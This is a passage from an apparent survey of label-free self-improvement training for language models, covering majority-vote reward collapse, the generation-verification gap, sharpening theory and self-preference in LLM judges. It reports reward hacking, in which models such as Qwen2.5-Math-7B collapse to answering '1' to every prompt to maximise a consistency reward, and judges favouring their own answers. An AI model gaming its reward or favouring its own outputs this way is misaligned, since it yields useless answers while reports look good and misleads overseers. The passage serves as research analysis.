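| Shafayat and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | DAPO, 17,398 problems | Peak at 400–600 steps, then collapse |
| Shafayat and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH, 12,000 problems | Collapse after more than two passes through the data |
| Shafayat and colleagues | Qwen3-14B-Base | DAPO | Collapse |
| He and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | DAPO | Collapse at about 1,000 steps with the most stable settings |
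| Rahman and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B | 1,024 science problems | Temporary gains, collapse after 500 steps |

After 1,200 training steps on DAPO, Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 1 to every prompt, usually with unrelated text around it. One complete response was the word "espionage", a dash and the number 1. In the experiment by Rahman and colleagues, Qwen2.5-3B also moved towards a single output on the science problems. The reward depended only on agreement between a model's answers, so a model could get the full reward by giving the same answer every time.

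This is a very pure form of reward hacking, because the useless policy earns the highest possible reward. It is also hard to notice from the training reward alone, which jumped in the SRT runs when accuracy on the test problems collapsed.

The evidence on self-certainty is mixed. He et al. found it among the slowest rewards to degrade on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, but Rahman et al. found that it led to collapse in every setting they tried, across both Qwen and Llama models.

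### Why every problem gets the same answer

In the two-question example, each question converges on its own majority answer, so the example doesn't predict this kind of collapse. All problems can end at the same answer only if training on one problem affects the answers to others. He et al. found that training was stable with up to 128 problems, while sets of 512 or more consistently led to reward hacking.

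Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, explains this with a simplified model in which each problem has two possible answers. The model's preference between them on problem $i$ is

$$z_i = u_i + \lambda v$$

where $u_i$ belongs to that problem alone and $v$ is shared by all of them, like a general fondness for one particular number. The constant $\lambda$ sets how strongly the shared part affects each answer. With $N$ problems, each $u_i$ gets only $1/N$ of the training signal, while $v$ collects signal from every problem at once.

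If half the problems favour one answer and half the other, their effects on $v$ cancel. Random sampling eventually upsets the balance slightly. Problems on which the model is still undecided then amplify the imbalance, because a small push towards one answer makes that answer win more votes. Problems on which it is already confident dampen the imbalance. (With three samples per vote, "undecided" means a probability between about 21% and 79%.)

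So the outcome depends on whether the model makes up its mind about individual problems before the shared preference takes over. More problems mean slower progress on each one, and more time for the shared preference to grow. Collapse begins at about

$$N_c \approx \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda^2 G}$$

problems, where $\delta$ is the size of the initial imbalance and $G$ is larger when the model starts out less confident. Doubling $\lambda$ cuts the safe number of problems to roughly a quarter.

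Ding also tested the idea on a small Transformer, the type of network that language models use. Removing the shared direction prevented the collapse, and restoring it brought the collapse back. However, the theory's predictions from the network's initial state were no more accurate than predicting collapse every time.

Shafayat and colleagues saw no collapse when training on a test of only 30 problems, and they suggest a related reason. The model soon gave the same answer on repeated attempts at nearly every problem, and the reward then had little further effect on the weights.

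### Attempts to prevent it

The simplest remedy is to stop training early. Shafayat and colleagues held out 1% of DAPO, about 174 problems, and used the true answers to find when accuracy peaked. Accuracy on their other test sets peaked at nearly the same step, so a small labeled set was enough. The true answers are still an outside signal, and without them the trainer has to guess when to stop.

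The researchers also trained a model on only the easiest third of DAPO. It didn't collapse in three passes through this set and performed about as well as a model trained with true answers on all of DAPO. Choosing the problems with the strongest majorities worked as well as choosing them with the answer key. However, the average reward soon reached about 0.9, which left the model little to learn from, and the researchers warn that longer training might still cause a collapse.

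Another option is to take the vote once, before training, and keep those labels. This stabilized SRT with about the same performance, because the model could no longer earn more by changing the majority. But the labels also can't improve with the model. *Co-rewarding* tries to avoid this trade-off. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Co-rewarding*, describe two main versions:

- **Co-rewarding-I** has another model, Qwen3-32B, rephrase each question. The majority answer to the rephrased question becomes the label for the original, and the other way round.
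- **Co-rewarding-II** takes the vote from a teacher, a copy of the model that changes slowly. At each step early in training, the teacher's weights move 1% of the way towards the current model's, and later only 0.01%.

The first version remained stable on MATH but still collapsed on a version of DAPO with about 14,000 problems. The second remained stable on both. These are the scores on 500 competition problems after training on DAPO:

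| Training reward | Qwen3-8B-Base | Qwen3-4B-Base | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4 | 71.2 | 39.2 |
| Self-certainty | 82.0 | 68.4 | 42.4 |
| Majority vote | 78.6 | 73.4 | 42.8 |
| Co-rewarding-II | 80.6 | 77.8 | 49.8 |
| True answers | 86.6 | 83.6 | 49.4 |

Co-rewarding-II beat plain voting with all three models, although self-certainty did better with the largest. When Zhang and colleagues kept the teacher fixed, scores fell by 2.6 points for the larger Qwen model and 4.8 for Llama.

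On GSM8K, the larger Qwen model reached 94.0% when trained with Co-rewarding-II and 87.2% when trained with true answers. This lead is less impressive than it looks because the untrained model's low starting score probably reflects the format of its answers more than its arithmetic. It scored 27.8% on these grade-school problems but 72.4% on the much harder competition problems.

Some newer methods change what the vote can reward. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, by Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), introduces CoVo, which checks whether the steps of a solution already point towards its final answer. A Llama model trained this way scored 51.2% on competition problems, compared with 51.8% when trained with true answers. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) proposes excluding the final answer's tokens from the update, so that training changes only the reasoning before it.

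*JURY-RL* (2026) proposes an answer by vote and then uses a proof check to decide whether to reward it. If the check is inconclusive, the method uses a fallback reward. Rewarding the unverified majority answer instead lowered the average score by 6.1 points, making it worse than plain voting with no proof check. Giving no reward in these cases lowered the score by 1.3 points. *JURY-RL* is less self-contained than the other methods because the proof checker provides an outside signal.

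### Why does it work at all?

He and colleagues attribute the early gains to amplification. On most questions the model's most common answer is already right, and training makes it give that answer more often. This explains a good deal, but if amplification worked on each question separately, the original model's majority-vote accuracy should have been the limit. Wilson and colleagues report that the single-sample accuracy of the model trained with TTRL was higher than that.

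Another explanation is that the content of the reward hardly matters. Shao and colleagues (2025) found that even random rewards improved some Qwen models. According to Rahman and colleagues, the gains sometimes matched those from rewards based on true answers. A random reward contains no information about which answers are right, so any ability it brought out was already in the model. Results on Qwen often don't carry over to Llama, which suggests that something in Qwen's earlier training makes it easy to improve.

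The study by Rahman and colleagues supports this emphasis on earlier training. They tested voting on Qwen and Llama models, and only Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which had extra mathematical pretraining, showed lasting improvement. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct did not improve. They then trained the base version of that Llama model on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and fine-tuned it on written-out reasoning for 43,500 problems. After this preparation, voting improved it. Fine-tuning on final solutions to the same problems, without the reasoning, was not enough.

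Voting can still work on unprepared Llama models. Zhang and colleagues trained the same Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with a vote on 7,500 MATH problems, and its score on competition problems rose from 39.2% to 46.8%, almost the same as when it was trained with true answers. The two studies used different training problems, which may explain their different results.

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, from October 2026, gives the reward itself more credit. Each update adds up the gradients from a whole batch of problems to get the direction in which to move the model's weights. Wilson and colleagues found that a problem's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's response to that problem. A wrong vote on a problem therefore has little effect on the model's response to it. The effect of wrong votes depends on whether those in the batch all push the model in a common direction.

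The length of a sum of $B$ gradients of typical length $s$ is

$$s\sqrt{B\,\bigl(1 + (B-1)\,\rho\bigr)}$$

where $\rho$ is the average cosine between two of them. The cosine is 1 for gradients in the same direction, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. With 256 unrelated gradients, the sum is only 16 times as long as a single one, because they mostly cancel. If $\rho$ is just 0.02, it is about 40 times as long. With Qwen3-4B-Base, gradients from true labels had an average cosine of 0.022 on problems where the majority was right. The errors introduced by voting had a cosine of less than 0.001, about the same as random rewards. As the batch grows, the useful signal therefore outgrows the errors.

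Wilson and colleagues compared the gradients from majority voting with those from true answers on three Qwen and two Llama models. After correcting for noise from the sampling of problems, they could not distinguish the directions of the two updates on any of the five models. In one batch, the majority answer was wrong on 76 problems, but the batch's combined update was still expected to make the right answer more likely on 82% of them.

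They also deliberately flipped about 20% of the true labels. Random flips left the average update pointing in the same direction, but flipping the same share according to response length reduced the cosine similarity with the correct update to 0.29. Intuitor's reward had a cosine similarity of 0.90 because it favours confident responses on every problem. Adjusting for length raised this to 0.97 on one Qwen model, but the adjusted reward reached only 0.76 to 0.79 on the two Llama models.

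Voting looked worse in the training runs than in the gradients. Wilson and colleagues trained only Qwen3-4B-Base, and only briefly. After 20 steps, its single-sample accuracy on 500 competition problems had risen by 23.7 points with voting as the reward and 26.2 with true answers. But its majority-vote accuracy rose from 74.7% to only 77.2% with voting, compared with 84.5% with true answers. Most of the gain from voting therefore came from the model giving its most common answer more often, as in the two-question example.

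Training on one problem can evidently help a model solve another. Among the hardest problems, none of which the researchers deliberately trained on, the model's majority answer was wrong on 66 before training. After training with majority votes as the reward, it was right on 13 of those, about three times as many as would have changed from drawing new samples alone. He et al. had seen something similar on a much smaller scale, when training on problems with mostly wrong labels led Qwen3-1.7B-Base to solve two other problems it had been getting wrong. Both results come from Qwen models, which is a real weakness because random rewards also help some of them.

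The errors may also stop cancelling out. Over nine consecutive steps, Wilson and colleagues found that the errors shared a slight direction and accumulated somewhat faster than chance would predict. Ding identifies a growing shared error as the cause of collapse, so wrong votes could do almost no harm in the first few dozen steps but cause collapse after several hundred. The runs were too short to test this.

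## When a model's judgement can improve its answers

A model that learns from its own judgements can improve only if it can recognise answers better than the ones it usually gives. The methods in the preceding sections therefore all assume that judging an answer is easier than producing one, an assumption that fits some tasks much better than others.

### A sudoku, a proof, a fact and an essay

Solving a sudoku means filling a grid so that no row, column or block repeats a digit. The solver may have to try many combinations, and their number grows very quickly with the size of the grid. Checking a finished 4-by-4 grid only requires looking for repeats in four rows, four columns and four blocks.

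Finding a proof also requires search, and a reader can check the proof one step at a time. But a reader who doesn't follow the argument may overlook a missing case, so checking an informal proof takes more skill than checking a sudoku.

A recalled fact has no steps to check. Someone who doesn't know the capital of Australia can't work it out, and has no obvious way to test the answer "Sydney". Judging an answer may still be easier than producing one, because people can often recognise a name they couldn't recall.

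A reader can recognise a good essay without being able to write one. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, point out that language models can also prefer a stronger model's text to their own. They treat such aesthetic judgements as a separate class because nobody can measure the quality of the text objectively. This makes it hard to tell whether a model judges essays well or merely prefers long ones.

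In *Language Model Self-improvement by Reinforcement Learning Contemplation without External Supervision*, Pang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the premise on a simple writing task. FLAN-T5 models wrote sentences that had to include given words, such as "dog", "frisbee" and "catch". People marked the sentences, and the same models then answered yes or no when asked whether each sentence used all the words correctly.

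| Parameters | Acceptable sentences | Correct verdicts | Correct verdicts from one fixed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 780 million | 27% | 42% | 73% |
| 3 billion | 39% | 54% | 61% |
| 11 billion | 60% | 66% | 60% |

Pang and colleagues conclude from the first two columns of results that evaluation is easier than generation. But a yes-or-no verdict is easy to get right by chance. Since 73% of the smallest model's sentences were unacceptable, it would have been right 73% of the time by always answering "no". Only the largest model was more accurate than it would have been by giving the same answer every time.

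### The generation-verification gap

Comparing two accuracies doesn't reveal whether a judge can improve the answers. Song and colleagues instead measure how much better the answers become when the judge filters or reweights them. They call this the generation-verification gap:

$$\text{gap}(f,g) = J\bigl(f[w(\hat u_g)]\bigr) - J(f)$$

- $f$ is the generator, and $J(f)$ is the average quality of its answers, such as the share that are right.
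- $\hat u_g$ is the score that the judge $g$ gives an answer.
- $w$ turns the score into a weight. A simple filter uses 1 for "accept" and 0 for "reject".
- $f[w(\hat u_g)]$ is the generator after reweighting. Each answer's probability is multiplied by its weight, then rescaled so that the probabilities for each question add up to one.

In self-improvement, $f$ and $g$ are the same model.

Suppose 40% of a model's answers to a question are right, and the judge accepts 80% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, it accepts 32 of the 40 right ones and 18 of the 60 wrong ones. So 64% of the accepted answers are right, compared with 40% of all the answers, a gap of 24 percentage points.

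If the judge accepts half of the right answers and half of the wrong ones, the share of right answers stays at 40% and the gap is zero. If it accepts half of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones, 20 of the 56 accepted answers are right, or about 36%. The gap is about −4 points, and training on the accepted answers would make the model worse.

In general, let $a$ be the share of right answers, $h$ the share of right answers the judge accepts, and $m$ the share of wrong answers it accepts. The gap is

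$$\frac{a(1-a)(h-m)}{ah+(1-a)m}$$

Its sign depends only on whether $h$ is greater than $m$. The factor $a(1-a)$ is zero if the answers are all correct or all wrong, because the judge's choice then makes no difference.

Verdict accuracy can rank judges in the wrong order. The first judge above gives the right verdict on 74% of the answers. A much stricter judge accepts 20% of the right answers and 2% of the wrong ones. It gives the right verdict on only 67% of the answers, but 87% of those it accepts are right. Its gap is 47 points, though the model has to write far more answers to get the same amount of training data. Because verdict accuracy doesn't determine the gap, the smallest FLAN-T5 model, with a verdict accuracy of 42%, could have a positive or negative gap.

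A judge that reliably prefers wrong answers also provides useful information. A small set of labeled answers would be enough to discover this preference and reverse the weights, as Song and colleagues point out, but the labels would be an outside signal.

### Why later rounds gain less

If training reproduces the accepted answers exactly, the model in the example starts its second round with 64% of its answers correct. How its accuracy changes after that depends on the judge's mistakes.

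| Share of right answers | Judge errs at random | Judge always makes the same mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 40% | 40% |
| After round 1 | 64% | 64% |
| After round 2 | 83% | 64% |
| After round 3 | 93% | 64% |

In the first column of results, the judge accepts 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones in every round, so each round multiplies the ratio of right to wrong answers by 80/30. The gains shrink because fewer wrong answers remain, but accuracy still approaches 100%.

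In the last column, the judge's verdict depends entirely on the kind of answer. Perhaps it never detects one algebra slip, which accounts for 30% of the wrong answers. Every wrong answer that passes the first round contains this slip, so the judge accepts them all again. It also accepts all the right answers that passed, since they are of the kinds it recognises. Both acceptance rates are now 100%, so the gap between them is zero. Training has doubled the frequency of the slip, from 18% of all answers to 36%.

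Real judges fall somewhere between these extremes. Song and colleagues found signs of the second pattern when they trained Qwen-1.5 7B on grade-school math problems over several rounds. When the model judged its own answers, training made them less varied, and on some questions the model seemed to settle on a wrong answer. The same thing happened when the judge was Qwen-1.5 72B, which is ten times larger, because the smaller model could still settle on wrong answers that the larger one accepted. It didn't happen when the researchers checked answers against the answer key.

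### Measuring the gap across models

Song and colleagues measured the gap in base models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families. Base models have not been through post-training, which might already have included some self-improvement. For each question, a model wrote 128 answers and judged each one once. In one judging method, the researchers compared the model's probabilities for the words "Correct" and "Incorrect". In another, the model wrote a short justification and a score from 1 to 10.

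The table shows results for Qwen-1.5 on GSM8K. The word method keeps the top fifth of answers to each question, and the written method keeps answers that score 8 or more.

| Parameters | Accuracy | Gap, one word | Gap, written score | Relative gap, written score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 11.3% | −1.4 | 0.0 | −0.1% |
| 1.8 billion | 32.8% | 2.7 | 1.0 | 3.1% |
| 4 billion | 50.2% | 4.6 | 2.1 | 6.9% |
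| 7 billion | 53.2% | 7.4 | 1.8 | 5.5% |
| 14 billion | 63.9% | −5.6 | 1.7 | 8.0% |
| 32 billion | 70.3% | −2.0 | 1.8 | 8.4% |
| 72 billion | 74.6% | 4.8 | 2.5 | 15.0% |

The one-word verdicts could produce large gains, but with the 14-billion-parameter model they lowered accuracy by 5.6 points. Written scores gave smaller but steadier gains. Requiring an answer to pass several kinds of check usually helped. For Qwen-2 72B, the combination had a gap of 3.7 points, compared with 2.5 for the best single method, so the methods did not all make the same mistakes.

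The relative gap divides each question's gap by its share of wrong answers, then averages over the questions. In the worked example it would be 24/60, or 40%. This makes strong models easier to compare with weak ones, since a model that is already 99% right can gain at most one percentage point. With written scores, the relative gap tended to rise with the logarithm of the computation used in pretraining, although the table shows a dip at 7 billion parameters. The absolute gap showed no such trend. The relative gap also showed no such trend in the two families of Qwen chat models tested, which matters because many self-improvement methods start from models that have already had post-training.

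Whether a small model can judge its answers seems to depend a good deal on how researchers ask it and how they use its verdict. Song and colleagues conclude that small models can't improve themselves, but their results support this only in part. Qwen-2 with 0.5 billion parameters had a gap of 3.4 points when the filter kept the top fifth of its answers by the one-word method, and −6.6 points when the filter used a fixed cut-off. Pang and colleagues also report gains from self-evaluation in models with 80 million to 3 billion parameters.

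When Song and colleagues paired different models as generator and judge, a larger judge increased the gap and a larger generator reduced it, since a better generator's mistakes are harder to spot. If one model fills both roles, making it larger improves its judging but also makes its mistakes harder to spot.

### When checking should be easy

The most surprising results are on sudoku, where Song and colleagues gave models 288 puzzles of 4 by 4 cells and told them exactly what to check. Keeping only the answers each model accepted raised accuracy from 8.8% to 25.8% for Qwen-2 72B and from 1.7% to 7.2% for Llama 3.1 70B. But this filter made almost no difference for most smaller models, and it halved Llama 3 70B's accuracy, from 1.6% to 0.8%.

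So a model may be unable to check an answer even when the check is quick. Song and colleagues suggest that the models' pretraining text contained examples of people checking mathematics but few of people checking a sudoku. They proposed this explanation after seeing the results and didn't test it, but it would explain why much smaller models could judge grade-school arithmetic.

### Facts

On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, Song and colleagues found gaps close to zero. Qwen-2 72B answered 41.5% correctly, and filtering changed this by at most 0.3 percentage points. They argue that a model either learned the fact or didn't, so judging its answers adds little. However, this test used only one-word verdicts, which had been unreliable in mathematics.

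Davidson and colleagues invented 150 facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and fine-tuned eight open models on ten paraphrases of each. The models learned to tell whether a proposed answer was right before they could supply the answer themselves. When they were then trained on unrelated facts, their recall collapsed, while their ability to recognise correct answers declined more slowly.

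The two papers define the gap differently, so this result is less encouraging for self-improvement than it looks. Davidson and colleagues compare recognition with recall. Early in learning, a model can recognise an answer that it almost never produces. Filtering the model's own answers would then leave almost nothing to accept, so the gap as Song and colleagues define it would be close to zero.

Davidson and colleagues also tested GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 on share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the right score half the time. It accepted 80% of the correct scores it was shown and 12% of the altered ones. If it judged its own answers at those rates, 87% of the ones it accepted would be right.

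The real figure is probably lower, because the researchers supplied the altered scores and a model is more likely to accept its own mistakes. If the model gives the same wrong score every time, filtering its answers can't recover the right one. Davidson and colleagues didn't test selection among a model's own answers. Giving the models more time to reason didn't meaningfully change their recall or their overall ability to judge the scores.

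Changed facts cause a further problem. When the researchers retrained the open models on a new answer to an old question, the models gave the new answer but often still accepted the old one. A judge that accepts both can't help the generator choose between them. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 had a milder form of this problem with the weekly music charts. They were less likely to reject a song for a given chart position if it had held that position in a neighbouring week.

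### Sharpening

A model can also have a better answer than the one it usually gives without recognising any error. *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, the theoretical paper on sharpening, uses the simplest self-reward that could capture this, the log-probability of the whole answer:

$$r_{\text{self}}(y \mid x) = \log \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)$$

The judge is then a calculation with the base model's own probabilities.

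Suppose a model begins an answer with "First" 60% of the time and with "Let" 40% of the time. Its most common continuation has a probability of 40% after "First" and 90% after "Let". The most probable complete answer therefore begins with "Let" and has a probability of 0.4 × 0.9, or 36%. The most probable answer that begins with "First" has a probability of 0.6 × 0.4, or 24%.

Greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at each step, starts with "First" and misses the most probable answer. Searching for that answer can take an impractical amount of computation when the text is long, but comparing the probabilities of two finished answers is easy. Five random samples include the 36% answer about 89% of the time, and choosing the sample with the highest log-probability then selects it.

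Training a model on the answers it selects can make it more useful without giving it new information, because it learns to give those answers at the first attempt. Most of the computation for the search is then done during training. Once an answer's probability exceeds one half, greedy decoding will always produce it.

Choosing a model's most probable answer helps only if its most probable answers tend to be right. In the models and tasks tested, correct answers generally had higher log-probabilities than incorrect ones. Choosing the most probable of 50 samples beat greedy decoding on every task for at least one model, but not for every model. It sometimes failed because short answers have higher probabilities and leave out useful reasoning. Dividing the log-probability by the answer's length, or taking a majority vote, generally gave larger improvements.

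The researchers trained only four combinations of model and task, chosen because selection had looked promising on them. For Phi-3.5-Mini, accuracy rose over greedy decoding by 19% in relative terms on competition mathematics, but by only 2% on GSM8K. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers reported the best checkpoint of each run.

### Coverage, and what the theorems require

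Selection can't find an answer that never appears among the samples. The sharpening paper measures this difficulty with a coverage coefficient:

$$C_{\text{cov}} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y^\star(x) \mid x)}\right]$$

Here $y^\star(x)$ is the model's most probable answer to prompt $x$, whether or not it is correct. If that answer has a probability of 36%, it turns up about once in 2.8 samples. The coefficient averages this expected number of samples over all prompts, so a few difficult prompts can dominate it. If the top answer has a probability of 50% for half of the prompts and 0.1% for the other half, the average is 501.

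Coverage gets much worse as answers get longer. A 300-token answer whose tokens each have a probability of 90% would appear about once in 50 trillion samples. The paper therefore also proves versions of its theorems in which answers nearly as probable as the top one also count.

The theorem for supervised fine-tuning concerns a model that trains on the most probable of its samples for each prompt. Suppose we want the trained model to give its top answer with a probability of at least $1-\delta$ on all but a share $\varepsilon$ of prompts. The number of samples it needs is, up to constants and logarithmic factors, at most

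$$\frac{C_{\text{cov}}\,\log|\Pi|}{\delta\,\varepsilon^2}$$

where $|\Pi|$ is the number of different models that training could produce. Halving the share of failures therefore takes four times as many samples. For a fixed $\delta$, no method that draws a preset number of samples per prompt and reads their probabilities can do much better in the worst case. The theorem assumes that some model in the class can reproduce the selected answers exactly and that training finds the best fit.

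A second theorem covers reinforcement learning with a variant of DPO, which uses just two answers per prompt. The theorem assumes a stronger coverage condition and requires the top answer to be more probable than every other answer by a fixed factor. If two answers are almost equally probable, their rewards barely differ, whereas the fine-tuning method picks the more probable one even if the difference is tiny.

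Reinforcement learning can do better if it explores, meaning that it gets a bonus for trying answers the current model rarely gives. The number of samples required then depends on how hard the class of models is to explore, rather than on coverage. The researchers work out this difficulty for simple linear models, where exploration can reduce the number of samples exponentially. Nobody has shown that full-sized language models have the structure this result requires.

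A written judgement could replace the log-probability in the general definition of sharpening, but the paper proves its positive results only for log-probability and includes no experiments with written judgements. A judge that writes out its reasons may detect a mistake in a very probable answer.

### A model of how the gap closes

Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, tried to predict the course of training from the gap at its start. They use the average negative log-probability of an answer, or uncertainty, as an inverse measure of ability. $U_s$ is the uncertainty of an ordinary answer, and $U_v$ is the uncertainty of the answer that the model selects from several samples. With $G = U_s - U_v$, their equations are

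$$\frac{dU_s}{dt} = -\alpha E, \qquad \frac{dU_v}{dt} = -\beta E, \qquad E \approx kG - b$$

The gap drives both kinds of uncertainty down, but ordinary answers improve faster than selected ones because $\alpha$ is greater than $\beta$. The gap therefore shrinks exponentially towards a limit:

$$G(t) = G_\infty + (G_0 - G_\infty)\,e^{-k(\alpha-\beta)t}$$

Suppose the gap starts at 10 units and ends at 2, and $\alpha$ is three times $\beta$. Then $U_s$ falls by 12 units and $U_v$ by 4. A larger starting gap allows a larger improvement.

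Sun and colleagues assume these equations by analogy with potential energy in physics and don't derive them from how a network learns. The fitted curves explained more than 90% of the variation over ten epochs of training on Phi-4-mini. But many processes that slow down and stop would fit an exponential curve, so this is only weak evidence for the mechanism.

Using uncertainty as the measure is a bigger problem. The model first gives each sample a written score and discards those below a threshold. A program then picks the remaining answer with the highest average log-probability per token. This step alone will usually give selected answers lower uncertainty, even if the written scores are useless. The self-reward thus combines written judgement with confidence, and the gap in uncertainty mostly measures confidence.

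As uncertainty fell, Phi-4-mini's accuracy on the training problems rose from 30.3% to 45.1% in competition mathematics and from 73.4% to 88.5% on GSM8K. Some of this gain may be due to formatting. In their own experiments, Song and colleagues found that part of the first round's gain came from models learning to put the answer where the marking program checked for it.

The equations predict the levelling off that Song and colleagues observed. In Qwen-1.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds on GSM8K, at a similar rate for every size. When the models gave one-word verdicts, the gap nearly disappeared after one round.

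Sun and colleagues also replaced some of the selected answers with answers from DeepSeek-V3, a stronger model. Their equations imply that these answers should raise the limit by about the same amount whenever they are added. In competition mathematics, Llama-3.2-3B reached 49.2% without them and between 51.3% and 53.5% with them, doing slightly better when they were added early. Part of the gain there was distillation from DeepSeek-V3. The outside answers didn't help on GSM8K, where Llama had already reached 88.7% without them and DeepSeek-V3 itself scored 91.2%.

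### Guarantees for repeated self-reward

The sharpening theorems cover one round of training with a fixed judge. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, extend the analysis to many rounds in which the latest model always supplies the reward, as in Self-Rewarding Language Models. After $T$ rounds with $n$ examples each, the share of prompts on which the final model gives its own top answer a probability of $1-\delta$ or less is at most about

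$$\frac{A + B}{\gamma\,\delta\sqrt{n}}$$

In this formula, $A = 1/\sqrt{c}$ and $B = \sqrt{\kappa_0}\,(1+\sqrt{nc})^{-(T-1)/2}$, where:

- $\kappa_0$ is the coverage coefficient of the starting model.
- $c$ is the lowest probability that any model in the run, including the first, gives its top answer on any prompt.
- $\gamma$ is the smallest lead, in log-probability, that a top answer has over the runner-up.

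As before, the class of models must contain the ideal result of each update.

$B$ shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds, but a poor start still weakens the guarantee through $c$. By the definition of $c$, the starting model never gives its top answer a probability below $c$, so its coverage coefficient can't exceed $1/c$. $B$ is therefore never larger than $A$, even after one round. This weakens the explanation Fu and colleagues give for why self-rewarding works, which is that repetition overcomes a poor start by shrinking $B$.

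With $c = 0.01$, for example, $A$ is 10 and $B$ is at most 10 after the first round. With 10,000 examples per round, $B$ falls below 1 by the third round, but $A + B$ only drops from at most 20 to about 11. More rounds can't improve the bound by more than a factor of two.

The guarantee is also weak for long answers. For the 300-token answer above, $A$ would be about 7 million, and the bound would be useless without trillions of examples. Two essays that differ by a comma may have almost the same probability, which makes $\gamma$ very small.

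The bound doesn't include correctness. A model that had collapsed to a single answer for every prompt, as happened in some of the voting experiments, would satisfy the guarantee perfectly.

Despite the paper's title, its reward is the log-probability that the current model assigns to an answer, whereas Yuan and colleagues had their model write a score out of five. These two rewards can rank answers differently, so the theorem doesn't explain Yuan and colleagues' results. A written score can still improve a model, but only while the model gives high scores to good answers more often than to bad ones, and log-probabilities can't show whether it does.

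## Errors and preferences a model passes on to itself

Filtering by a model's own judgement works only while the model accepts good answers more readily than bad ones. That is least likely where the model makes the same mistakes as a judge that it makes as a generator. Both roles usually use the same or nearly the same weights, so anything the model learned wrongly in earlier training can affect both.

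### Random and shared mistakes

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 20 wrong. Ten of the wrong answers contain arithmetic slips. The other ten apply the false rule that a price returns to where it started after rising by 20% and then falling by 20%, when it actually ends up 4% lower. When the model checks its own answers, it catches a slip 80% of the time, but it never catches the false rule because it applies the same rule again.

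If the model checks each answer once, it misses two slips and all ten applications of the false rule. If it checks each answer nine times and takes a majority vote, it misses only about 0.2 slips on average, but still misses all ten false-rule errors. A different judge that catches 80% of both kinds of mistake would miss four wrong answers when checking once. If its errors are random, a majority vote over nine checks would reduce that to about 0.4.

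The same thing happens when a judge gives scores. If each score has a typical error of $s$, and the errors of any two readings have a correlation of $\rho$, the average of $k$ scores has a typical error of

$$s\sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}}$$

Meta-Rewarding averaged 11 judgements of each answer. This would reduce the typical error by 70% if the judgements' errors were unrelated, but by only 26% if the errors had a correlation of 0.5. At that correlation, averaging more judgements could not reduce the typical error by more than 29%.

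### A preference for the model's own text

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, tested whether models favour their own writing. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 model summarised 2,000 news articles. Each model then compared its own summary of an article with one by another model or a person, without being told who wrote which. In one test it chose the better summary, and in another it identified its own. The researchers presented each pair in both orders and averaged the results, since Llama 2 reversed 89% of its preferences when the order changed.

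GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 all showed some preference for their own summaries. GPT-4 also identified its own 73.5% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. After fine-tuning on 500 articles, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 could identify theirs more than 90% of the time, and the better a model became at this, the more it favoured its own summaries. Models fine-tuned on unrelated tasks, such as counting vowels, showed the same relationship. On one of the two news datasets, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 preferred another model's summary when it was falsely labelled as their own.

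Panickssery and colleagues did not measure which summaries were better, so a model might have preferred its own because they were of higher quality. They had only indirect evidence against this. Two models often each preferred their own summary of the same article, although at most one of the two summaries could be better than the other.

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) covers mathematics, factual questions and code, where answers can be checked independently. In the study, 11 models compared their own answers with those of seven others. On competition mathematics problems where only one of the two answers was right, Qwen2.5-72B was correct 97% of the time when it preferred its own answer. But when its own answer was wrong, it still chose that answer 86% of the time.

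These figures are compatible because the model's own answer was usually the better one. If its answer were right in 95 of 100 such pairs, the model could choose its own answer every time and be justified in 95% of its choices, yet miss all five of its mistakes. A high rate of justified self-preference is therefore poor evidence that a model can find its errors.

A judge might also choose its own wrong answer simply because it can't solve the problem. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. In their version of the mathematics test, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers a 54.1% chance of beating a right one and other models' wrong answers about a 34% chance. That leaves a difference of about 20 points attributable to self-preference, though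 the result comes from only 20 questions.

Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the self-preference measured by earlier methods exceeded this control. The rerun of the news-summary experiment found none above the control, and GPT-4 was 18 to 23 points more likely to choose another model's inferior summary than an inferior one of its own. GPT-5, not a person, decided which summaries were inferior. On factual questions, some larger models still clearly favored their own answers.

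Newer models still rank their own answers higher than other judges do. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 questions from practising physicians. Each model then ranked all eight unlabelled answers to every question. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven did. The difference ranged from 0.32 places for a Qwen model to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Revealing who wrote each answer reduced the average difference by only 0.09 places, so hiding authorship does little to prevent this bias.

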